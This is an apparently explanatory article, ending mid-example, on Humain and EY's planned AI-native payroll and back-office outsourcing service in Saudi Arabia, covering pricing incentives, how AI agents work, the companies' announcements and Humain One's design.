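# Humain and EY's planned AI-native outsourcing service in Saudi Arabia

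## Outsourcing, AI agents and the companies involved

On 30 September 2026, Humain and EY announced plans for what they call Saudi Arabia's first "AI-native" business process outsourcing service, according to EY's *Newsroom*. Humain is an AI company controlled by the country's sovereign wealth fund, and EY is an accounting and consulting firm. AI agents, programs that carry out office tasks by operating other software, would work alongside human staff to run whole office functions for client companies.

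### Handing over a payroll

Business process outsourcing (BPO) means paying another company to run a recurring office function to an agreed standard. Call centres are the best-known kind, but companies also outsource bookkeeping, invoice handling, recruitment and payroll. The provider does the work itself on a continuing basis. When a company buys software instead, its own staff still do the work, and when it hires consultants, they normally leave after finishing a project.

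CairoScene's *HUMAIN & EY to Develop Saudi Arabia's First AI-Native BPO Service* (2026) lists payroll among the existing uses of Humain One, Humain's platform for building and running agents. Every month, someone at a company with 2,000 employees has to collect hours and absences, add new employees and remove those who left, apply overtime, allowances and deductions, calculate each person's net pay, get a manager to approve the total, send a payment file to the bank and answer complaints. If the company outsources its payroll, the provider does nearly all of this. The client still decides whom it employs and on what salary, and it usually keeps the final approval. It also remains the employer, so staff who are underpaid will hold it responsible rather than the provider.

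A client that outsources its payroll hands over its employees' names, salaries and bank details. It also loses the clerks who knew details such as which warehouse's night shift is still on an old allowance. After some years, it may have nobody left who could run a payroll, which makes it hard to take the work back and almost as hard to check it.

In return, the provider promises to meet service levels, which are measurable standards set in the contract. For example, 99.5% of payslips must be correct and all wages must reach the bank by the 27th. For 2,000 employees, a 99.5% standard allows ten wrong payslips a month. Contracts commonly penalize a missed service level with a deduction from the next bill.

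A provider's payroll error rate depends heavily on how the parties count errors. If a manager at the client sends an overtime sheet two days late and 40 people are underpaid, it may be unclear whether that counts as the provider's error. Counting incorrect payslips also gives the same score to ten payslips that are off by five riyals and ten employees who receive nothing. The system that produces the payslips often produces the error report too, so a client that wants an independent figure has to do some of its own checking.

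### Who gains when the work takes fewer hours

Providers usually charge per worker, per transaction, per result, or by a mix of these. Under a per-worker contract, the client pays a monthly rate for each person the provider assigns. Under a per-transaction contract, the client pays for each unit of work, such as a payslip, however many people it takes. Under a per-result contract, payment depends on an outcome, such as payslips that are correct and on time, or an agreed amount of money saved.

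An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice between charging per clerk and per payslip matters once software takes over part of the work. Suppose ten clerks run the payroll for 2,000 people, and each costs the provider 10,000 riyals a month. The provider charges either 12,000 riyals a month per clerk or 60 riyals per correct payslip, so the client pays 120,000 riyals either way if every payslip is correct. Under per-payslip pricing, the provider also forfeits 300 riyals for each wrong payslip, and 1% are wrong. AI agents then halve the hours, leaving five clerks, and the software costs 15,000 riyals a month.

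| Way of charging | Client's monthly bill, before → after (riyals) | Provider's margin, before → after (riyals) |
|---|---|---|
| Per worker | 120,000 → 60,000 | 20,000 → −5,000 |
| Per transaction | 120,000 → 120,000 | 20,000 → 55,000 |
| Per result, 1% errors | 112,800 → 112,800 | 12,800 → 47,800 |

When a provider that charges per worker automates work, the client gets the whole saving and the provider loses money. The provider therefore has a reason to automate slowly or to add a separate fee for the software. A provider that charges per transaction keeps the saving, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. Clients who expect this write a yearly price cut into the contract.

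When the client pays per result, the provider also keeps the saving, but only while quality holds. In the example, an error rate of just under 6% would wipe out everything the provider gained from the agents. This arrangement puts most of the risk of AI mistakes on the company that chose to use AI, which gives clients a strong reason to prefer it. Its weakness is that the two companies have to agree on what counts as a result and who caused a failure, which can quickly become contentious, as with the late overtime sheet. CairoScene's account of the Humain and EY plan doesn't include a price, so it is unclear which of these incentives would apply.

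### Agents, chatbots and older automation

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a multi-step task by operating other software. A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to respond to text with text. Developers give the model a goal and a list of actions it can take, such as looking up a staff record, entering a figure or sending an email. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text so that it can pick the next one. This repeats until the task is finished or the case goes to a person.

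Suppose a manager emails the payroll team that an employee is moving to the Jeddah office on the 12th, with a new housing allowance from that day. A chatbot can explain how to split the month's allowance between the old and new rates, but a clerk still has to make the changes in the payroll system. Older automation, often sold as "robotic process automation", follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, such as changing a code in the database when a certain box on a form contains "transfer". It handles the standard form quickly and cheaply but can't process the email, because nobody wrote a rule for emails. An agent can extract the name and date from the message, find the employee's record, enter the change and queue it for approval. If the database holds two people with that name, it can email the manager to find out which one is moving. A case that the automated process can't settle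 and passes to a person is called an exception.

This flexibility makes agents less predictable. A fixed rule fails the same way every time, so once someone spots the fault, they can fix it permanently. An agent can enter a wrong date that looks reasonable, and can handle the same email differently on a second attempt. A careful design therefore leaves the arithmetic to conventional payroll software and uses the language model for reading, sorting and correspondence. The categories also overlap more than their definitions suggest, since many chatbots can now operate other software and vendors of older automation have added language models to their products.

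In a press release about Humain One, EY (2025) contrasted autonomous agents with "static chatbots" and with conventional business software, which it associated with "static workflows and large teams". Part of this contrast is sound, since an agent differs from a program that only answers questions by acting across several systems in sequence. But the release does not report a test of how often the agents complete such a sequence correctly, which is the measure that matters for payroll.

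Humain also offers agents without outsourcing. Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi-backed Humain partners Turing to scale enterprise AI agents globally* describes a marketplace, hosted on Humain One and developed with the US firm Turing, where businesses can find and deploy agents for human resources, finance and legal work. A company that gets a payroll agent there still has to supervise it and handle exceptions, whereas an outsourcing provider does that work and sells the client the finished payroll.

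### What "AI-native" is meant to add

The companies call a process "AI-native" if it is designed around AI agents from the start. According to CairoScene, the service would combine agents, automation, analytics and human expertise across entire processes, rather than apply AI to "isolated tasks".

In the payroll example, adding AI to a single task might mean giving the clerks a tool that reads timesheets, while clerks still handle every other step as before. The designers of an AI-native payroll would instead start by having agents handle the whole run, from timesheets to payment file, and then decide where a person has to approve something or take over an exception.

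Redesigning a whole process can save more time than automating one step, because much of the delay in office work comes from waiting between steps. Cutting the reading of timesheets from an hour to a minute achieves little if the file then sits in someone's inbox for days. But people also notice mistakes at those handovers. A clerk who retypes a figure may see that it has an extra zero, whereas a continuous automated run can carry the error through to the bank. Redesigning the process also means changing the client's approvals and its links to other systems, which costs more at the outset than adding one tool and is harder to undo.

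The industry has no agreed test for whether a service is "AI-native". No standard sets what share of the steps agents must perform, or how many payslips they must process without human involvement. Without a definition, nobody can verify the claim that this service is the first of its kind. Arab News' *PIF's Humain, EY to develop Saudi Arabia's first AI-native outsourcing service* (2026) accordingly attributes the phrase to the companies.

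EY's existing business blurs the line between conventional and AI-native outsourcing. Its American arm already sells outsourced finance work, which EY's *Finance Managed Services* (2026) describes as a combination of people, processes and technology that enables "AI-driven improvement". The Saudi plan combines largely the same elements. Any difference lies in how much of the work agents do and how much people do, which can't be determined from the label "AI-native" alone.

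### PIF, Humain and EY

The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which invests money for the state. It was founded in 1971 and is chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Like other such funds, PIF buys shares in existing companies, but it also founds new ones in industries the government wants to build up. Its projects serve Vision 2030, the national programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. Arab News presents the outsourcing plan as part of Vision 2030 too.

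PIF launched Humain in May 2025 and still holds the majority. The oil company Aramco owns 49%, which it bought in a deal that MEED's *Aramco acquires stake in PIF-backed Humain* (2026) reported as complete. Humain's company description in a May 2026 press release lists four lines of business: data centres, computing infrastructure and cloud platforms, AI models, and AI products for particular sectors. Humain calls itself "full-stack" because it wants to own every layer, from the building that houses the chips to the program a payroll clerk uses.

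Humain has moved quickly since its launch in May 2025. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists partnerships with Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Adobe and xAI, and plans for data centres that could reach several gigawatts of capacity. Humain's products include the Arabic-first language model Allam, a chatbot called Humain Chat, a line of computers called Horizon, and Humain One. By September 2026, the company was preparing for a possible public share sale, with no definite timetable or size.

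Most of that list concerns building and selling technology, which differs from running an office function for another organisation. Humain has since gained some related experience by acquiring CNTXT in November 2026. CNTXT, a Riyadh company founded in 2022, sets up and runs cloud and other technology systems for public and private organisations. Wamda's *HUMAIN acquires Saudi tech firm CNTXT to expand enterprise AI services* (2026) reports that Humain is taking on CNTXT's workforce and customer relationships. The two companies did not disclose a price. Running a client's computer systems is closer to outsourcing than selling chips is, but it is still quite different from running payroll for 2,000 people.

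EY, formerly Ernst & Young, brings both accountants and its own AI agents to the partnership. It is one of the "Big Four" accounting groups, and it audits companies' accounts and sells tax work, consulting and advice on strategy and transactions. *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026* (Bramwell, 2026) ranks it third in the world among accounting firms and reports that its revenue grew 7% in dollar terms that year. A year earlier, it had 406,000 staff and expected to spend more than $1 billion annually on AI products, including hundreds of agents, according to Iacone in *EY Fees Rise Steady 4% Driven by Tariff Swings, AI Surge*.

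The Saudi agreement involves EY MENA, EY's Middle East and North Africa practice. It has worked in the region since 1923 and has over 8,500 people in 27 offices across 14 countries (EY, 2026). Its staff make up roughly 2% of EY's worldwide headcount.

The distinction is also legal, because EY is a network of firms rather than a single company. The central company, Ernst & Young Global Limited, is a British company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. According to the legal note under EY's 2025 release, each member firm is a separate legal entity and the central company provides no services to clients. The US members are two limited liability partnerships organised in Delaware, according to EY's *Transparency Report 2025* (2025). A promise by EY MENA therefore does not bind the US members or the network as a whole unless they also sign an agreement.

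Publicity about the partnership has not always distinguished EY's global network from EY MENA. Zawya's *HUMAIN and EY announce global strategic partnership* carried one version of the 2025 release, in which EY's global innovation chief, Joe Depa, said "we can help governments and enterprises". The version on EY's own site names EY MENA in the headline, replaces the global partnership with an "ambition", and quotes Depa as saying that EY teams are helping Humain to offer the product. If a Saudi company outsources its payroll and wages are paid incorrectly, the entity named in the contract owes the remedy, and the $57 billion network around it may owe nothing.

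## What Humain and EY announced

Humain and EY have announced joint work twice, in October 2025 and on 30 September 2026. The first announcement was about turning EY's software tools into agents on Humain One, and only the second proposed an outsourcing service. Both mostly describe what the companies hope to do, so they are good evidence of the companies' intentions but not of whether an agent will process a payroll correctly.

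### The first agreement

Humain presented Humain One in October 2025 at the Future Investment Initiative, an investment conference in Riyadh. It named EY, the chip company Groq and the US software company Replit as partners at the launch, according to *Enterprise AI platform HUMAIN ONE launches with strategic partners* (2025). Groq's machines in Dammam run the platform's AI models, and Replit's users can build applications for it. EY was to look for ways to turn its existing AI tools into Humain One agents.

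The companies picked six corporate functions to start with, and EY's release names tools for four of them.

| Function | Planned use | EY tool named |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | Recruitment, background checks, skills development | Skills Foundry |
| Tax and zakat | Automated filings | AI Tax Factory |
| Accounting and audit | Oversight of accounts | Virtual Internal Auditor |
| Risk management and governance | Customer identity checks, compliance | None |
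| Corporate development | Strategy and valuations for mergers and acquisitions | Competitive Edge, Transaction Diligence AI Agents |
| Financial due diligence and valuation | Quarterly and annual reviews of financial statements | None |

Zakat is an Islamic wealth levy that Saudi-owned companies pay. Due diligence is the investigation of a company's finances before someone buys it or invests in it.

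The list is odd for an outsourcing business. Companies might well outsource tax filings and identity checks because they recur, but most companies rarely buy another company. The list also omits payroll and invoice handling, which are typical outsourcing work. It looks more like a selection from EY's existing advisory business, and it gives little sign that Humain and EY were already planning to run office functions for clients.

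The release is also vague about benefits. It says governments and businesses can expect "efficiency improvements measured in multiples" but doesn't specify whether this refers to hours, costs or errors, or what the starting point is. Either halving the hours spent on payroll or cutting them by 90% would fit this description.

### How EY reworded it

Zawya carried a version of the announcement that called the deal a "landmark strategic partnership". Press reports were quoting that version by 28 October 2025, before EY published one with a more cautious headline on 6 November. On 29 October, Ismail (2025) also described EY as a global firm in *HUMAIN, EY partner to advance AI Transformation in Saudi Arabia*, citing an official release.

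EY changed the body of the announcement as well as the headline. In the Zawya version, "the partnership" aims to deliver products to Saudi organisations, while in EY's version Humain aims to offer them. Solutions "created through this partnership" became solutions "created through this work". The word "partnership" does not appear in EY's version, although Abdulaziz Al-Sowailim, EY MENA's chairman and chief executive, still speaks of a "collaboration".

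EY did not explain the changes. Accounting firms have ordinary reasons to avoid the word "partnership", because it can suggest shared profits and responsibility and because audit firms face limits on business ties with companies they audit. The edits may also just reflect a routine legal review. EY's text presents Humain as the seller and EY as a supplier of tools, and it is the better guide to what EY was willing to endorse publicly.

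Both versions are also inconsistent about how firm the plan was. They open with EY integrating its tools into Humain One, but the next paragraph mentions only an effort to "explore" how to redesign those tools as agents, which doesn't commit anyone to redesigning them.

The announcements don't establish that the first agreement produced any working agents. A year later, CairoScene listed payroll, knowledge management and workplace productivity as existing uses of Humain One, but didn't mention the EY tools from that agreement. These were only examples, so some of EY's tools may be running on the platform.

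### The outsourcing plan

Under the 2026 plan, Humain provides the AI infrastructure and agent technology. According to CairoScene, EY contributes functional expertise, industry knowledge and "go-to-market capabilities", meaning help selling the service. Together they intend to redesign whole processes. For payroll, for example, Humain would presumably supply the agent that reads the timesheets, along with the computers to run it. EY would know how Saudi employers calculate overtime, which approvals a finance director will insist on, and which companies might want to buy the service.

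These roles cover building and selling the service, but not running it. Somebody has to take over when an agent can't match a bank account to an employee, and answer the phone when a salary doesn't arrive. The plan includes "human expertise", but CairoScene's account doesn't say whether these people would work for EY, Humain or a third company. Humain's purchase of CNTXT five weeks later doesn't answer that question, because CNTXT's staff support AI and cloud systems, as Wamda reported, rather than payrolls.

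Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, described the product differently in 2025 and 2026. At the 2025 launch, he spoke of an AI that "executes tasks autonomously" and of helping organisations to "break free from legacy systems". In 2026, according to CairoScene's paraphrase, he wanted to combine agents, automation and human expertise in a single operating model. The plan's stated aims now include making more use of technology that clients already own, reducing complexity and raising productivity. The companies set no targets for these aims.

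The newer pitch is easier to sell because a company that has spent years setting up its payroll software will be reluctant to replace it and will want to know that a person can step in. The product may have changed less than the pitch, since clients could already connect Humain One to their existing software when it launched.

EY said of the 2026 plan that it would draw on its finance, audit, tax and advisory services as the platform expands. These cover nearly everything EY does. Audit is the most sensitive of them, because a firm that helps run a company's payroll may not be allowed to also audit that company.

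### Hired adviser or business partner?

Reports describe EY's role differently. CairoScene writes that Humain "has engaged EY" to develop the service, which is the usual phrase for a client hiring a consulting firm. Arab News writes that Humain and EY MENA are "expanding their collaboration", which could describe many kinds of arrangement.

The difference determines how much EY has at stake. To use invented numbers, if EY designs the service for a fixed fee of 3 million riyals, it earns the same amount whether the service attracts fifty clients or none. If EY instead receives 20% of what clients pay, a client billed 120,000 riyals a month brings it 24,000, and it needs a little over ten such clients for a year to earn 3 million. EY would then lose money when a client left over wrong payslips, so it would have a strong reason to care about such errors. It would also have a reason to recommend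 the service to companies it advises, even if another provider would suit them better.

EY's role in selling the service is some evidence that EY will get a share of the revenue, but consulting firms also charge for advice on how to price and market a product. Humain's deals with other consultancies don't settle the question either. *HUMAIN and McKinsey to collaborate on delivering AI transformations in Saudi Arabia* describes McKinsey's deal as both a client relationship and a strategic partnership. Accenture's role also includes redesigning core business processes, according to *HUMAIN names Accenture as Strategic Reinvention & AI Partner in Saudi market*.

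A paid advisory role seems somewhat more likely than a joint business, given the word "engaged" and EY's removal of "partnership" from the earlier release. EY could also earn a fee for the design work and a commission on sales.

EY might also run part of the service itself. In May 2025, it launched an outsourced finance service built on business software from the German company SAP, with AI included, and advertised it to fast-growing companies as a source of "cost certainty" (EY, 2025). EY therefore has relevant experience that Humain lacks, and a product that could compete with the one it is helping Humain develop.

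CairoScene's account of the Saudi plan mentions no joint company, so a prospective client can't tell from it whether the contract would be with Humain, EY MENA or both. The founders of OnviForce, which sells AI-native outsourcing from South Africa, were clearer about their arrangement. CXM's *CallForce and OnviSource Think Traditional BPO Is Already Obsolete* reports that the founders, a South African outsourcing company and a US automation firm, announced OnviForce as a joint venture.

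### What a client would still need to know

CairoScene's account gives no price, launch date, first client, contract value, staffing plan or service levels, and doesn't address liability for errors. Some of these omissions are normal this early. Companies seldom publish outsourcing prices because they negotiate them with each client, and Humain and EY may not have a first client yet. They may also have settled some of these points privately.

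Humain and EY gave no launch date, so there is no deadline against which to judge their progress. An observer in 2028 could not tell a slow project from an abandoned one. Naming a first client would make progress easier to judge, but a contract with one of the many Saudi companies that PIF owns or controls would be weaker evidence of demand than a contract with an unrelated business that had compared several offers.

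"Contract value" could mean what Humain pays EY or what clients pay for the service. A large payment to EY would show that Humain is serious about the project, but only payments from clients would show demand for the service.

Staffing figures would probably be the best evidence of whether the service deserves to be called AI-native. If a client's payroll used to take ten clerks, and the new service needs eight people to do the same work at the same quality, the AI agents are doing much less than if it needs two. The count would have to include staff at EY and any subcontractors, or the companies could make the number look smaller by moving people between employers.

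Service levels and liability matter most to the client. Suppose an agent applies the wrong overtime rate and overpays 300 employees by 400 riyals each. The client then has to recover 120,000 riyals from its own staff, some of whom may have resigned. Humain may argue that its software followed the rule it was given, and EY may argue that it only advised on the rule. A good contract would make one company liable to the client for the whole error and let the two providers divide the cost between themselves. It would also specify whether compensation is capped, as it commonly is in outsourcing contracts.

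### Is it the Kingdom's first?

Saudi outsourcing companies were offering AI well before Humain and EY announced their service. In February 2025, 19 months before the announcement, the telecoms company stc Group launched an outsourcing subsidiary called upsource by solutions, built out of its call-centre business. The subsidiary handles human resources, finance, operations management and customer service, according to stc's release, which Zawya (2025) carried. Humain and EY's planned service covers some of the same functions. The same month, upsource signed a three-year agreement with Cognizant, a US technology services company. CXO Insight Middle East's *Upsource by Solutions and Cognizant join forces to elevate business process outsourcing* (2025) reports that the deal would give clients access to a finance product that uses generative AI, along with other automation software.

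Earlier Saudi plans for this kind of work also involved AI agents. In February 2026, the AI company Dyna.Ai and the Saudi technology firm ejada Systems announced that they would bring agents into the country's call centres, according to *Dyna.Ai Partners with ejada Systems to Scale AI Agents to Production* (2026). This is a weaker counterexample because the deal supplies technology to call centres, which many companies run themselves rather than outsource. By May, using AI to improve outsourcing was a topic at an industry forum, according to the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), which took part.

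Rival accounting firms sell similar services. Grant Thornton Saudi Arabia advertises "technology-enabled" outsourcing, which need not involve AI. PwC's *What AI-enabled service bundling means for Middle East organisations* describes something closer to the Humain and EY plan, with Gulf companies asking for human resources, IT, finance and procurement under one operating model. It also credits AI-led managed services with cutting turnaround times at Saudi service centres for citizens by 45–50%. PwC has an interest in this market, and a faster turnaround doesn't show how much of the work AI does. Still, Humain and EY were clearly not alone in planning to combine several office functions and run them with AI.

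The claim to be first is strongest if it means having agents run whole functions, rather than using AI somewhere in a service. PwC's *From automation to advantage* (2026) found that companies mostly use Arabic-native language models for conversation with customers, and that getting AI to take over entire workflows has proved difficult. It also reports that more than 20% of questions to Arabic chatbots still need a human, and that general-purpose models reach only about 30–50% accuracy on Arabic financial text. These figures can go out of date within months as models improve. If they are roughly right, though, few Saudi competitors can have had agents running a complete finance or payroll function, which supports the claim, and Humain and EY are attempting something that others have found difficult.

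Saudi Arabia already has outsourcing services that use AI. Humain and EY's service could be the first there in which agents carry out most of a back-office function from start to finish, but only if it opens before a competitor offers the same. *Saudi AI firm Shaffra helps firms save up to 800,000 work hours* (Diaaeddine, November 2026) describes a Saudi competitor that already supplies businesses with "digital employees".

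## How Humain One would run an outsourced process

Humain and EY's service would rely on Humain One to turn an employee's request or a manager's email into finished office work. Public evidence of how the platform does this is mainly press releases, a software directory listing and stage demonstrations.

The press releases and the listing show which features Humain offers, but not how well they work. A demonstration is somewhat better evidence because an audience can watch the software complete a task, though the company picks the task and prepares the data.

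Saejong Lee, the head of Humain One, demonstrated the software live at its October 2025 launch. Alomar's *PIF-backed AI firm Humain unveils next-generation agentic operating system at FII* quotes Humain's description, "showcasing the system's capabilities to attendees", which doesn't include what Lee asked the software to do. A flawless demonstration would prove little about reliability. An agent that mishandles one leave request in 20 would still have a 95% chance of getting a single request right on stage, and about a 60% chance of getting ten right in a row. If a client sent it 400 requests a month, it would get about 20 wrong.

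### From a sentence to a changed record

Humain One is a layer on top of Windows (IDC, *Humain's Horizon Pro*, 2025) through which people give instructions to other business software. HUMAIN (2025) called it an "agentic AI operating system" at its launch, but Windows is still the operating system in the usual sense, the software that controls the computer's hardware.

Users see only the language interface, where they type or speak a request. Tareq Amin's example was an employee who tells the computer, "I would like to go vacation next week", and never opens a leave form. This is convenient, but the request lacks the exact dates a form would require. "Next week" could mean five working days or seven calendar days, which can affect the employee's leave balance and pay. A well-designed interface would reply with exact dates and wait for the employee to confirm them.

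The orchestration software breaks the request into tasks and assigns them to agents. For the holiday request, one agent would check the remaining leave and ask the manager for approval, and another would adjust the pay if the leave is unpaid. Capterra's *HUMAIN ONE Software Pricing, Alternatives & More 2026* (2026) lists a feature that has agents pause for human input at key steps and hand over tasks "beyond their confidence or authority".

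Limits on an agent's authority are easier to enforce than limits based on its confidence. Ordinary software can block any agent from raising a salary by more than 1,000 riyals without a signature, however high the agent's confidence is. A confidence limit relies on the model's own estimate of whether it is right, and that estimate can be high even when the model has matched an email to the wrong one of two employees called Mohammed Al-Harbi.

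The models interpret the request and choose each action. Humain named Allam, its Arabic-first model, as the basis of Humain One, although IDC noted that Humain gave its September 2025 demonstrations in English. Humain has given different accounts of where the model runs. In its September laptop announcement, HUMAIN (2025) said Allam ran on the device itself, with the cloud for heavier work, and Amin told the audience that a user's data "doesn't go anywhere". A month later, HUMAIN said all the models behind Humain One ran on Groq's machines in Dammam. Running the model on a laptop matters little for payroll, because the salaries of 1,000 people have to be in a shared database anyway.

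Agents then need links to the client's existing systems. The cleanest link is an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send structured instructions to another. Capterra lists an API for Humain One. The receiving program can reject an entry that breaks its rules, such as a start date before the employee's birth. Where an old program has no API, an agent can operate it through the screen as a clerk would. heise online's *Humain shows 14-inch Horizon Pro notebook with AI user interface* predicts that agents will use this method to take over much of the Windows software that companies still depend on. Screen control works with almost any program, but it is slower and can fail when a software update moves a button.

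The number of links can become very large. In *Inside HUMAIN*, Ali quotes Amin on a customer that ran 2,981 applications at a cost of $2.5 billion a year. A payroll service would need only a few links, perhaps to the staff database, the time clocks, the accounting system and the bank, but each would have to work every month.

The last layer is the system of record, the database with the authoritative version of each salary or invoice. Humain offered clients a choice between connecting their existing systems and moving to its own. At the October 2025 launch, Humain's system was live for HR but still in development for finance and procurement. Payroll needs both HR and finance, because salaries and leave come from HR records and the payments are recorded in the accounts. A client that moved to Humain's HR system at launch would therefore have needed another company's accounting software to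 complete payroll.

An outsourcing client seems more likely to keep its existing systems than to replace them. IDC analyst Bryan Ma doubted that replacing SAP or Workday, two widely used business software suites, would be straightforward. The 2026 plan with EY also includes a commitment to make more use of technology that clients already own. If Humain One keeps its own copy of the staff data, the two versions could become inconsistent, so the contract should specify which database takes precedence when they differ.

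### The agents

Humain named five HR agents at the launch.

| Agent | Advertised work |
|---|---|
| Leave Manager | Leave requests, approvals and tracking |
| Expense & Travel Manager | Trip planning, expense approvals and reimbursement |
| Payroll Manager | Payroll processing with "real-time visibility" |
| Recruitment Manager | Finding and screening candidates, and onboarding new employees |
| Employee Support Manager | Questions about HR policy, payslips and company documents |

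Each description is one sentence long, and the one for payroll is among the vaguest. It describes processing as "accurate, secure, and timely" but doesn't specify whether the agent calculates pay, passes figures to conventional payroll software, or can send money. An agent that only prepares a draft is much safer than one with access to the company's bank account.

Leave and expenses are easier to automate because both consist of many small requests that somebody checks against a written policy. A mistake usually affects one person and is easy to reverse. Recruitment involves more judgement, and its agent is the only HR agent that Humain describes as working "in collaboration with hiring teams". Recruitment also affects payroll directly, since a wrong starting salary entered during onboarding is repeated every month until somebody notices.

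Humain announced a Contract Manager that drafts non-disclosure agreements, gets them approved, applies government-certified digital signatures and records each action. Non-disclosure agreements are among the most standardised contracts companies sign, so an agent that handles them well may still be unable to check a supplier's price terms, a task closer to what a client would want from outsourced procurement.

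The launch also included HUMAIN Code, a tool for building agents with plain-language instructions. It may matter more to the EY plan than any of the named agents, because every client has its own rules. For example, one employer might pay a night allowance by the hour and another by the shift. EY's specialists could use HUMAIN Code to adapt an agent to each client without waiting for Humain's programmers. Their changes could also introduce errors, so someone would have to test each one before payday.

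### A platform that keeps changing

In October 2025, Humain said it was launching a marketplace where developers could publish and sell agents, and in March 2026, it announced a partnership with Turing to build one. Turing brings experience in evaluating and fine-tuning models, and the two companies also plan to set quality and safety standards for agents. By July, Capterra described the marketplace as offering additional agents that Humain had vetted. If a client's payroll relied on an agent from the marketplace, the agent's developer could also be at fault for a wrong payslip.

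In May 2026, HUMAIN (2026) announced a version of Humain One on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Its core components are:

- HUMAIN Code, for building AI products
- HUMAIN Guardian, for testing their quality
- HUMAIN Eye, for detecting security risks
- H2O, a toolkit for creating and coordinating agents
- HUMAIN Fabric, for bringing in and managing a company's data

This list includes none of the HR agents from the launch. The AWS version seems to be more a tool for building agents than a finished set of them, although customers might still get the HR agents separately. Much of the announcement also concerned future plans. Humain One "will" be available on AWS's online marketplace, and AWS had not yet opened its group of data centres in Saudi Arabia. Where a client's payroll data may go also depends on Saudi law.

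Humain One's agents could end up running on any of a growing number of models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS and HUMAIN to Build a Full-Stack AI Ecosystem in Saudi Arabia* reports that close integration is expected with Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers. In September 2026, Humain announced humain-m3, an Arabic model commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports further agreements with Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. A client should therefore ask which model processes its payroll emails and whether Humain can replace it without notice.

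Replacing a model can improve the service and still cause new errors, because two models may interpret the same email differently. Before a new model goes live, it would be sensible to rerun last month's payroll changes through it and have a person check every difference. HUMAIN Guardian's advertised "continuous validation" might include such a test, but Humain's description is too general to tell.

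Humain One is easily confused with HUMAIN OS, a conventional Linux-based operating system that Humain is developing with KORA Systems. Humain showed an early version in September 2026 and aims to sell it in 2027, according to CairoScene's *KSA's HUMAIN Unveils 'AI in a Box' and AI-Native OS* (2026). The outsourcing service shouldn't have to wait for HUMAIN OS, since Humain One already runs on Windows.

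Alhamawi (2026) reports in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* that Humain plans to make a model with 3 trillion parameters available in Saudi Arabia in December and to own its whole technology stack, built and operated in the Kingdom. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. According to the announcement, this would be the largest model that anyone can download and run. A bigger model may be better at understanding a badly written overtime request, but it would do little for the parts of payroll that conventional software already handles, such as adding up allowances.

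### Who uses Humain One

Humain is the only company for which there are public claims about running payroll on Humain One, and even these don't agree.

| Account | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Amin, as quoted by TechFinitive | 11 people in payroll | An AI agent that runs the whole HR system |
| Ali | 11 employees in payroll | One person and an AI agent |
| IDC | 11 staff in HR | One person and an AI agent |

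TechFinitive's *Humain Horizon Pro PC* quotes Amin at the September 2025 laptop launch. All three accounts ultimately rely on the company's word, but they differ greatly. If the 11 people made up the whole HR department, the agents also took over much of recruitment, leave and staff questions, which is a much broader claim than if the 11 worked only on payroll. It also matters whether one person or nobody is in charge of payroll, particularly to an employee whose salary is missing.

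The saving may also have causes other than agents. Ali describes Humain as a merger of public and private entities, and combining several payrolls into one saves work with or without AI. Humain also scrapped its third-party business software, wrote its own HR and payroll tools with the help of AI, and retrained staff. Amin recalled that the old payroll department had used many consultants, and a new chief executive might have dropped them anyway.

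The claim is not a published result, and it also leaves out most of what a client would need to judge it. Humain hasn't said how many employees it was paying, how many payslips were wrong, or how much work moved to managers in other departments. If it had only a few hundred employees, a payroll team of 11 was large to begin with. Humain had existed for about four months when Amin made the claim, so it couldn't have tested the system on a full year of bonuses, pay rises and departures. The claim could still be true, since one person may well be able to run a young company's payroll with new software.

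Humain's experience may not carry over to clients, given Amin's own view of why AI projects fail. Zawya's *HUMAIN CEO says AI success depends on execution* (2026) reports a 2026 speech in which he said that 90–95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing because of mindset and execution, and "almost never" because of the technology. Humain could design its processes from scratch under a chief executive who wanted agents, whereas an outsourcing client might have twenty years of special allowances to account for and a finance department that does not want to change.

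Reports of wider use leave it unclear whether the agents are already doing the work or are only capable of it. AI Magazine's *HUMAIN'S Bold Leap into Agentic AI* (2026) describes more than 150 Humain agents as "able to manage" functions from payroll to project management. Elsewhere in the same issue, AI Magazine (2026) describes them as "already managing" such functions. Neither description includes a number of transactions or customers.

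Turing agreed in March 2026 to become the first US customer, but the announcement doesn't specify which functions Turing would run on Humain One. Turing is also helping to build the platform, so it isn't an independent customer. Capterra had no user reviews of Humain One as of July 2026. This is only weak evidence of low use, because large companies usually buy such software directly and seldom review it online.

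### One month's payroll

Suppose a food distributor in Riyadh with 1,000 employees outsources its payroll to the new service. Humain and EY have not published a step-by-step account of how they would run it, so most of what follows is inferred from how payroll normally works and from products other companies sell. All the figures are invented.

| Step | What Humain or Capterra describes | Status of the step |
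|---|---|---|
| Collect changes | Agents for leave, expenses and onboarding | Partly documented |
| Calculate pay | A payroll agent, but not its method | Inferred |
| Check against last month | Nothing specific | Inferred |
| Pass on exceptions | Agents that pause or hand over tasks | Partly documented |
| Obtain approval | Approval of leave and expenses, but not of payroll | Inferred |
| Pay | "Timely" processing, but no link to a bank | Inferred |
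| File | Nothing specific | Inferred |
| Answer questions | An agent for payslips and HR policy | Documented in outline |

Even for the documented steps, the division of work between agents and people and the ways of catching errors are inferred.

The month starts with collecting changes. The distributor paid 997 people in October. In November, 12 people join, 9 leave, 29 have a new salary, allowance or bank account, and managers send in 350 entries for overtime and absences, for a total of 400 changes. The leave and recruitment agents supply some of these from their own records. Another agent reads the rest from spreadsheets and emails, matches each to a staff number and puts it in a queue. Managers still have to confirm that their staff worked the overtime, and someone in HR has to check new salaries against signed contracts.

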